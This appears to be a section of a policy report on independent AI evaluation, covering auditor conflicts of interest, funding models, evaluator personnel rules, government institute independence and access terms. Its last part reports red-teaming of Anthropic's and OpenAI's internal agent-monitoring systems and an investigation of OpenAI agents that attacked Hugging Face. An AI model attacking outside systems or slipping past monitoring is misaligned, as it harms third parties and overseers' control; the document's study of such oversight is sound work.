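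Limits on consulting are worth copying for AI because a firm that designs a developer's safeguards and then audits them is judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, uses almost this example to criticise the White House accord, which calls for outside assessors without defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does have this gap. Separating testing from consulting isn't always easy, because good testers often suggest how to fix what they find. A reasonable rule would let an evaluator describe a weakness and recommend a remedy, but not both build the remedy under contract and later certify it.

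### Europe's rules for online platforms

The European Union wrote the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, after all these failures. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and no fee may depend on the result. The European Commission's 2023 delegated regulation on these audits requires platforms to confirm that an auditor meets these conditions before hiring it.

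Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform picks and pays its auditor and checks the auditor's independence. On paper, some of these safeguards are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat, where an audit firm had to leave after three years. The comparison is a little unfair, because platforms must publish their audit reports, and the Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of global turnover. A platform that bought a flattering audit would risk having the Commission contradict it. But the Commission can't investigate everything, and nobody routinely repeats a random sample of the auditors' work. A legislator who copied Article 37 for AI would sensibly limit the other work an auditor can do for a developer, but would leave the developer free to choose a lenient one.

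### How much income from one client is too much

Financial auditors also face limits on how much of their income may come from a single client. British ethical rules generally stop a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fees. Under the international accountants' code, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from a client of public importance for two years running must disclose this and have an outside accountant review its work. After five years above that level, the firm normally has to resign.

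Suppose a specialist AI audit firm earns $8 million a year, including $2 million from two equally priced audits for one developer. That developer provides 25% of its revenue, far above both the 15% and 10% limits. To keep both audits, the firm would need total revenue of about $13.3 million to meet the 15% limit, or $20 million to meet the 10% limit. If it dropped one audit instead, the developer would provide $1 million of its remaining $7 million, or about 14%, which meets only the 15% limit.

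These limits are hard to apply in a market with so few clients. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord, charged each the same and did no other work would get 16.7% of its revenue from each. It would break the 15% rule even with every possible customer. A strict limit would therefore push the work toward large firms with many other clients. Such firms depend less on any one audit, but they are more likely to sell AI products or advice.

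A revenue limit can entirely miss an evaluator's dependence on one client. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, which was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue and far below either limit, but Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that handled its account. Regulators could partly correct for this by also measuring dependence at the office or team that does the work. New evaluators might need a few years to get under the limit, and regulators could allow this if the evaluators publish the percentage in the meantime.

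### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest current arrangement in AI raises this difficulty. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation of Anthropic's models, trying to break their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for this directly. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

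Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. The companies' other business ties create a stronger conflict of interest. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they would be damaging a product that their colleagues use and help clients adopt.

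This is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business between a developer and its evaluator. Anthropic itself has said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm can meet those conditions and still have many reasons to want the developer to succeed.

There are good arguments for going ahead anyway. Evaluators need to hire people now, and if they wait for governments to set up a fund, several more generations of models could go without close outside inspection. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate safety. Anthropic has been open about who is paying, and it also uses METR, which it doesn't pay. If both evaluators published on the same questions, readers could see whether the paid one was consistently more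 lenient. But Accenture's report alone shouldn't satisfy a law that requires an independent audit, unless Accenture first gave up much of its Claude business.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Earlier disclosure would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI, a research group, released it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for previous models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only after this announcement.

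The dispute broke out in January 2025. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that it was keeping back a separate set for independent testing. Epoch admitted it should have insisted on being more open with contributors.

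No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but Epoch said OpenAI might have used a more powerful setup, more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own tests. The funding made an ordinary technical disagreement look suspicious, and outsiders had no good way to settle it.

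Epoch wasn't auditing OpenAI, so the usual rules about audit fees would not have applied. A developer that pays for a test may gain the right to see it, own it or decide when others learn about the deal. Contracts for safety tests should therefore name the funder from the start, state who can see the questions and answers, and reserve some questions that the developer never sees. The reserved questions matter even if the funder is trustworthy, because they let other people verify the score.

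### Who else could choose or pay

A regulator can choose the evaluator and make the developer pay. Kalkar and colleagues explain that when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wants an independent review of a bank or other regulated firm, either the regulator or the firm can appoint the "skilled person" who carries it out, and the firm pays in both cases. For AI, having the regulator choose would keep the main advantages of making developers pay, which are that the company creating the risk bears the cost and the budget can grow with the industry. The regulator would need legal authority over the developer and enough knowledge to choose well, and it would have to stop the company from delaying payment or underfunding the evaluation.

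Philanthropy lets evaluators work without taking developers' money, and METR's recent donations show that it can support a serious organisation. It can also pay for work that no developer would commission, such as investigating a risk that the whole industry prefers to ignore. But Koivula and Tlaie consider this funding too unpredictable and too small for a system that has to cover every leading developer. A donor may lose interest, or care about one kind of catastrophe and neglect another. Donations also don't give evaluators access to unreleased models.

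Government evaluators have no commercial reason to please a developer, and they can use classified information about weapons that private firms may never see. They may also build up expertise over many years. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart has far less. That difference is a warning, since a change of government can shrink an institute or redirect its work. Public salaries also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. A government that wants its national AI industry to grow, or uses the same models in its armed forces, also has conflicts of interest.

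Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The German inspection associations now known as TÜV are a good precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible audit, or it could choose the auditor itself.

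However, an insurer cares about the losses it has to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an AI-assisted attack causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. It has little reason to pay for tests that would only make the larger disaster less likely. Boiler explosions, by contrast, happened often enough for insurers to learn from them, and usually hurt the boiler's owner or people nearby. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult and that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. Insurance seems more useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records, than for biological weapons.

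Customers, like the investors who paid for credit ratings, want accurate information. A hospital group could commission an audit of a medical AI system before buying it and choose an auditor with no ties to the developer. But if one group pays for an audit and publishes the result, the others benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Small buyers also can't force a developer to show them anything. A large buyer such as a government could make an audit a condition of its contracts, but it would mainly want to know whether the product works for its own purposes.

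Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one model because they have so little evidence about how well the alternatives work. They warn that relying on clients to pay risks turning audits into rubber stamps.

### A compulsory pooled fund

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is a fund that all large developers pay into and someone else spends. In the most detailed version, by Kalkar and colleagues, a public authority or independent body would approve evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator. The law would require companies to pay in advance, with higher fees for larger or more complicated evaluations.

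Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The administrator would first reject any bid without adequate methods, security or expertise, then compare prices. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but couldn't propose a friendlier one. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages, and would earn the same whether they found the system safe or dangerous. Paying a bounty for each failure would bias them toward reporting failures.

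The cost is modest. Suppose the fund pays for two $1 million audits a year at each of six developers. The audits cost $12 million, and a 25% reserve brings the total to $15 million. If the developers split this equally, each would pay $2.5 million, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies.

Kalkar and colleagues want a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. In this example, repeating 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat, would cost $2.4 million if each repeat cost as much as the original. That would leave $600,000 for incidents, less than the price of one more audit. Doing both properly would require either a larger reserve or repeating only the most important parts of each audit.

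Koivula and Tlaie would raise more money faster through an "AI Assessment Fund". They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would come to $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Six companies paying the lower amount would provide $60 million a year, four times what the example needs, which could pay for much deeper audits. The fund would also grow as companies spent more to build more powerful systems, though a company that rented its computers might pay too little.

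Their fund could begin without a new law, because they would ask the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The speed is attractive, but members of a voluntary fund can punish it by withdrawing their money. If one of six equal contributors left after an unfavorable report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and the others would know they could do the same.

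A company can voluntarily give its evaluator some financial independence. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. They prefer the example of American drug regulation. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have had to pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products, and they can't choose a different reviewer if they expect a bad answer.

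A compulsory fund also has weaknesses. Evaluators would need to please its administrator instead of developers. If the fund provided most of the work in the industry, an administrator who disliked alarming reports could ruin an evaluator more easily than any single developer could. Developers would also have good reason to lobby over who ran the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce these dangers with published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and a public body that approves the budget. It would still be sensible to fund some evaluators separately, through philanthropy or government, so that they could criticise the fund.

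A fund would also do little about an evaluator's personal shareholdings or hope of a future job with the developer, and it wouldn't guarantee access. A developer that can't choose its evaluator may try to give it as little access as possible, so developers need a legal duty to cooperate as well as a duty to pay.

None of these bodies exists yet, and setting them up could take years. In the meantime, legislators could copy the most useful part of the Gujarat system by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. A public body could assign an evaluator from an approved list for three years, at a fee fixed in advance, and let the developer end the contract early only for proven misconduct or incompetence. The developer would still pay, but the evaluator would have much less to lose by reporting bad news. The public body could then have another team repeat part of the work, so that evaluators,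 like Gujarat's auditors, know their results might be checked.

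## Managing conflicts of interest in people and public institutes

A public body can choose an evaluating firm and set its fee, but the person leading the review may still own shares in the developer, hope to work there or be married to someone who does. Government institutes don't depend on fees, but they answer to politicians. Good character is only a partial defence, because experiments suggest such ties can sway people who believe they are being fair.

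### The experiment on forensic experts

Courts have long had trouble with experts whose opinions suit whoever is paying. This may be partly because lawyers pick experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether working for one side also changes an expert's judgment.

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for assessing sex offenders, in return for doing paid work later. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back after a few weeks to score case files for what they thought was a real client. The researchers had randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. A lawyer playing the client spent 15 minutes presenting that side's view and, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013),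 hinted at future work. Both groups then scored the same case files.

One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, is scored out of 40 and requires judgments such as whether an offender is superficially charming. On the three main cases, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defense experts, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers compared every possible pair of experts from opposite sides, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Normal variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The other tool, the Static-99R, leaves less to judgment. Its scores differed less between the sides, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

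The largest difference between the two sides' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 73% of the time a prosecution expert would give the same offender a higher risk score than a defence expert would, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

Scores also varied widely within each side. For one offender, prosecution experts gave between about 12 and 35 points and defence experts between about 17 and 34, so nobody could have identified a biased expert from a single score. The experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts, the defence's or both shifted their scores. It also can't separate the effect of talking to the lawyer from loyalty to a client or hope of more work. The difference matters for AI because a pooled fund would stop the developer paying the evaluator directly, but the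 developer's staff would still talk to the evaluator. Evaluators who work inside a company may have these conversations for months.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each one that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Overall ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between these groups. But those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those hired by the alleged victim's side. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, and this made no significant difference. Rules that require evaluators to reason carefully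 might therefore not remove this kind of bias.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, and it excludes nobody. It works best if people know when a conflict is affecting them, but professionals often fail to notice how far one has compromised them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

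A later paper, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed their own biased conclusions. An evaluator in that position could sincerely declare that their shares had not influenced them. Murrie's experts had a similar blind spot. Those in public jobs thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, while older and younger experts each thought the same of the other group.

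Readers also have trouble using a disclosure. If an evaluator with $2 million in shares estimates a 5% chance that a safeguard will fail, a reader may not know whether to treat it as 6% or 20%. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore made this objection to American audit reforms in 2002, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web. They added that disclosure could make auditors more biased. One possible reason is that people who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to say what suits them.

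When radical reform was proposed in accounting, a scholar named Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point about the data, since an experiment can show that judgments shift without showing how often real audits reach the wrong conclusion. But rule-writers can act on the experiments with little effort. Evaluators should declare their interests to someone who can reassign them, and do so before the work begins, because a note in the finished report comes too late for reassignment.

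### Shares in a developer

Some shareholdings matter much more than others. An evaluator who owns $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a damning report cut their value by 5%. An evaluator with $100,000 in an index fund with 2% of its assets in the same developer would lose $100 from the same fall.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under review and make them disclose indirect interests. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This is a compromise, because many of the people who understand frontier AI best own shares in a frontier developer, often a former employer. If the company is still private, they may be unable to sell at short notice.

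Suppose only 20 people have the skills to test a model for help with biological weapons. Eight own shares in the developer and five worked there recently, including three of the shareholders. Excluding these ten people, and another four who work for rival developers, leaves six. That might be enough for one team, but nobody would be left to repeat its work. If the rule against shares and recent employment applied only to team leaders, the administrator could choose leaders from the six and other members from all 16 people who don't work for rivals, enough for two teams of eight.

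The compromise still leaves shareholders doing much of the testing. They should at least take no part in the final judgment on whether the developer's claim is justified. A blind trust wouldn't help, because the owner would know what was in it. Shareholders could irrevocably promise the shares to charity, though that is a lot to ask in return for a few months' work. The developer could also buy the shares back, but someone else would have to set the price, because the developer would be making a large payment to its own evaluator. The same rules should cover evaluators who own shares in rival developers, since they might gain from a harsh report.

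### Future and past jobs

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Disclosure does little, since few people announce a job they only hope for, and recusal is only possible once they have applied or received an offer. A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator can't join a company they assessed, works even if no one knows what the evaluator hopes for. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their post before taking a paid job at a bank they examined.

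*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the waiting period could also cover jobs with the developer's competitors. That would also help protect trade secrets. But AI has few leading developers, so a wide ban could shut evaluators out of most of the best-paid jobs, and good people might refuse to become evaluators. Evaluation organisations could pay people during the waiting period. If two employees earning $250,000 each left for developers every year, a full year's pay for both would cost $500,000. A large firm could afford this more easily than a small non-profit, and a public fund could cover the cost for both.

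Former employees of a developer may be loyal to old colleagues or resent them, and either feeling could affect a report. Nobody should ever assess a safeguard they helped to build, because the conflict of interest in judging one's own work doesn't fade with time. For other assessments, a waiting period of a year or two is reasonable for the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees take part as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, which keeps their knowledge available.

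Such a subcontractor could end up doing most of the work while the official leader is in charge only in name. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that improved results in financial auditing. The audit report should also say what each person with a conflict did.

### Family, friends and rotation

Recusal is a good rule for close family because it excludes few people. Evaluators whose partners work for a developer should not review that developer, and a partner's shares should count as the evaluator's own. Recusal is harder to apply to friends because the field is small, and people who test models have often studied, worked or lived with people who build them. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at the company might exclude the whole team. Evaluators can still disclose close friendships and avoid interviewing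 their friends or judging their work.

Evaluators will form new friendships during the job, especially in embedded assessments. Rotation deals with this by replacing them before they become too attached. It may also encourage them to be thorough, because they know a successor will look at the same systems.

The evidence for mandatory rotation is weak. Charnock and colleagues point to rotation rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing, but the existence of a rule doesn't show that it works. Gujarat's old audits were unreliable despite a three-year limit, but we can't tell whether rotation had any effect, because every plant was under the same rule.

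After Congress declined to make American companies rotate their audit firms, its General Accounting Office studied the idea. The office reported in 2003 that most large audit firms and companies expected rotation to raise costs and make audit failures more likely in the first years with a new client. These were largely predictions from people who would have borne the cost. American law does require audit firms to replace the lead partner on a public company's audit every five years, so the firm keeps its knowledge of the client.

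Rotating individuals also makes more sense for AI than rotating firms, because so few firms can do the work. If a new evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, replacing the whole team every year would take up a quarter of its time. Replacing the whole team every three years, or a third of it each year, would take up about 8%, but the yearly rotation would always keep someone who remembered the previous year's promises. Where even that is impossible, Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the team's findings.

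### When evaluators think alike

Evaluators with no financial or personal ties to a developer may still share assumptions about which dangers matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this could leave independent evaluation open to ideological as well as industry capture. A team whose members entered the field because they feared losing control of AI might search hard for signs of scheming and spend little time on faulty medical advice, while a team that considered such fears science fiction might do the reverse.

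Experts' choices about which work to accept can leave a pool of evaluators with similar views, even if nobody intends it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. About 68% would accept work from any source (the prosecution, the defence or the court), and 20% would accept none. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those who refused all of this work opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who would work for anyone.

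Something similar could happen in AI. People who think a developer is reckless may refuse to work with it, while those who think AI is harmless may see no point in evaluating it. The survey measured willingness to take cases, though, so it doesn't show that the remaining experts reached biased conclusions.

The usual reply is that the relevant expertise comes from this same community. People learn how to bring out a model's hidden abilities by working at developers or in AI safety research, and Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with earlier connections to a developer. Even the literature on independent evaluation shows how small the field is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom also helped write Brundage's proposal for frontier audits.

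This is a convincing argument for hiring these experts, but it doesn't justify letting them decide on their own which risks deserve attention. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, and leave evaluators to apply them. The evaluators would still decide what to test and how to interpret the results, so it also matters who is on the team.

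*Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini, 2013) describes how Hawaii's courts appoint three people to evaluate a defendant separately in felony cases. One must work for the state health department and two must come from outside it, including at least one psychiatrist. An AI equivalent might combine a specialist in testing models, a biologist from outside the AI industry and a security expert, each of whom would write down a conclusion before seeing the others'.

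The benefit of a mixed team of evaluators depends on how different its members' blind spots are. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 2.7% of these flaws. But if 10% of the flaws are invisible to anyone with their shared training, and their other mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about 11%. Hiring more people with the same training cannot bring that figure below 10%. Mixed teams cost more because outsiders need time to learn about AI, and their members will disagree more often. The team's report should explain those disagreements, since an average would hide them.

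Disclosure, cooling-off periods and recusal are poor tools for managing conflicts that arise from evaluators' own beliefs. Evaluators cannot recuse themselves from their opinions, and requiring them to declare their beliefs could become a political test for employment. That danger is greatest when the employer is a government.

### Political pressure on government institutes

The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more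 influence and money.

The centre was already in a weak position. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been running it as acting director. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

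An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports part of the story. It relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

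None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. But outsiders have little to check, because the administration has also not published its testing rules. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to do so, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

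### Protecting a public evaluator

Legislators can give a public institute four main protections.

*A statutory mandate* sets out an institute's duties in law. If the law requires the institute to test certain models and report its findings, a minister can't quietly give the work to someone else. But legislators may take years to update the duties as AI changes, and a mandate means little if the institute has no money or no director.

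*A fixed term for the institute's head* makes it harder to dismiss them over an unwelcome report. The US Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, serves for 15 years. AI changes too quickly for a term that long, but five or six years would outlast a presidential term. The law should still allow dismissal for misconduct or incompetence, with written reasons. American courts have limited how far Congress can protect the heads of executive agencies from the president, so the protection might be stronger in a body that answers to Congress.

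*The right to publish* lets the head release findings without political approval. The American road safety agency publishes its crash-test data. An AI institute would have to withhold some details about weapons and trade secrets, but the law could list the permitted reasons for withholding and require the institute to say when it had used them. The law could also set dates for reports, so that people would notice if one failed to appear. Developers who cooperate voluntarily might share less if they expected bad news to become public. Giving the institute a legal right of access would solve that problem.

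*A protected budget* stops a government from punishing the institute by cutting its funds. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which would pay for about ten Level 2 audits if the centre did nothing else. Congress could commit money for several years at once, or charge developers a compulsory fee. Multi-year funding makes it harder to correct a wasteful institute, and a fee gives the industry a reason to lobby over the amount.

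Publication rights are probably the best place to start. They require few resources, and they make pressure on the other three easier to see. They would have mattered in the American case, where the centre went silent and Congress had to ask why. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft in Congress that would give the centre the main role in licensing private evaluators of frontier models. A White House that controlled the centre could then influence those evaluators as well.

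Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, but that doesn't make it independent of ministers, who changed its name and emphasis in 2025. Its staff are civil servants, so general rules on declaring interests and taking outside jobs cover their personal conflicts. To judge the institute's political independence, an outsider would also need to know who can delay a report, whether the head can be dismissed for an unwelcome finding, and how many years of funding are secure.

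Public institutes can protect each other to some extent. When two countries' institutes test the same model, a government gains less by suppressing a finding if its ally is free to publish it.

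## Setting the terms of access and publication

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still publish a misleading report if the developer gives the evaluator too little access or edits the report. Few laws yet specify what a developer must show or what an evaluator may publish, so the two sides usually agree on these terms by contract. They should do so before work starts, because an evaluator who needs more access halfway through a review has little leverage except the threat of leaving.

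The nearest thing to a common standard for these contracts is AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them under four headings:

- *Access.* Evaluators can at least put any question they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
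- *Resources.* They have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- *Autonomy.* They control the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of its results.
- *Transparency.* They are open about their methods.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested, so AEF-1 calls only for "sufficient" access. That is reasonable in a general standard, but a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what counts as sufficient, so their contract has to be more specific.

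### What the evaluator may see

The EU's Code of Practice is similarly vague, calling for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make the term more precise.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Wording in the code | When it might be suitable |
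|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A model with a significant jump in ability |
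| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results |

The researchers matched the levels to the code's wording using their own interpretation. "Best practice" is the lowest of the three levels, although it sounds like the highest, so on this reading a developer might comply by giving evaluators little more than a chat window.

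The level of access matters for a claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Evaluators who test only the public product may find that it refuses every dangerous question, which doesn't show whether the model could help if it didn't refuse. If the developer also gives them a version that doesn't refuse, they can test this. With white-box access, they can also retrain the model, as someone who had stolen the weights might.

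Developers can give evaluators a lot without going beyond black-box access. To test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) received remote access to the final model, to a version without the usual restrictions, and to the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its practices.

These levels describe access to a model and are less useful for checking claims about a company, such as a claim that it properly monitors the AI agents its staff use. To check such claims, Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to combine evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents. An evaluator might read a policy requiring staff to review every alert, ask staff whether they do, and then set off an alert to see what happens. Even employee-like access won't reveal everything, because staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator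 can't see.

### The first embedded assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. Anthropic fixed some of them, one within a day. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

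In the pilot, one person looked at some of one company's systems, and neither side committed to doing it again. METR's public account describes no formal route Rein could have taken if Anthropic had declined to fix what he found.

That summer, Rein did similar work at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three weeks they spent with access to the company's code, monitor settings and internal documents. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. They too found new weaknesses, but they examined the system as it stood on 21 July and left out changes that OpenAI was already making. Their public account appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished, so readers learned about the system as it had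 been three months earlier.

### Time and computing power

METR and Redwood also investigated an incident at OpenAI in which agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators gained from the extra time.

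On its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in all. On the third visit, the team also discovered that a word it had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. If the team had stopped after the second visit, it would have published that mistake and seen less than a quarter of the transcripts.

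Two days wasn't unusually short. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the January paper on access levels. Charnock's later work on embedded assessments recommends a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't possible, a fixed period is easier for both sides to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. A contract could set a fixed period and let the evaluator extend it once, by a stated number of days, if an agreed question is still unanswered.

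Computing power limits an investigation in much the same way. OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and the team estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. At first the team could process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, which OpenAI later raised to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, going through them once would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. On a short visit, this speed largely determines how many questions the investigators can ask.

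The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes took time to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and the team couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading. A contract could let evaluators use another company's model instead. If the developer didn't want to send its transcripts outside the company, the evaluators could run a model with downloadable weights on the developer's machines.

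The team faced other limits that more time and computing power would not have removed. It couldn't put questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too. It could request data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't examine them directly. The two sides had also agreed to limit the work to seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, so the team didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

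METR had wanted investigations of this kind to go further. The Decoder reports that METR called for investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For even more thorough work, it suggested removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed. A developer can be very open about the questions it agrees to and still exclude the most important one, so evaluators should publish the questions they asked to investigate but the developer didn't agree to.

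### Who keeps the notes

Rein wrote a 26-page report on his three weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic received it, but only some of his METR colleagues did, and their version was redacted. This protected Anthropic's secrets but meant that METR couldn't fully check its own employee's work.

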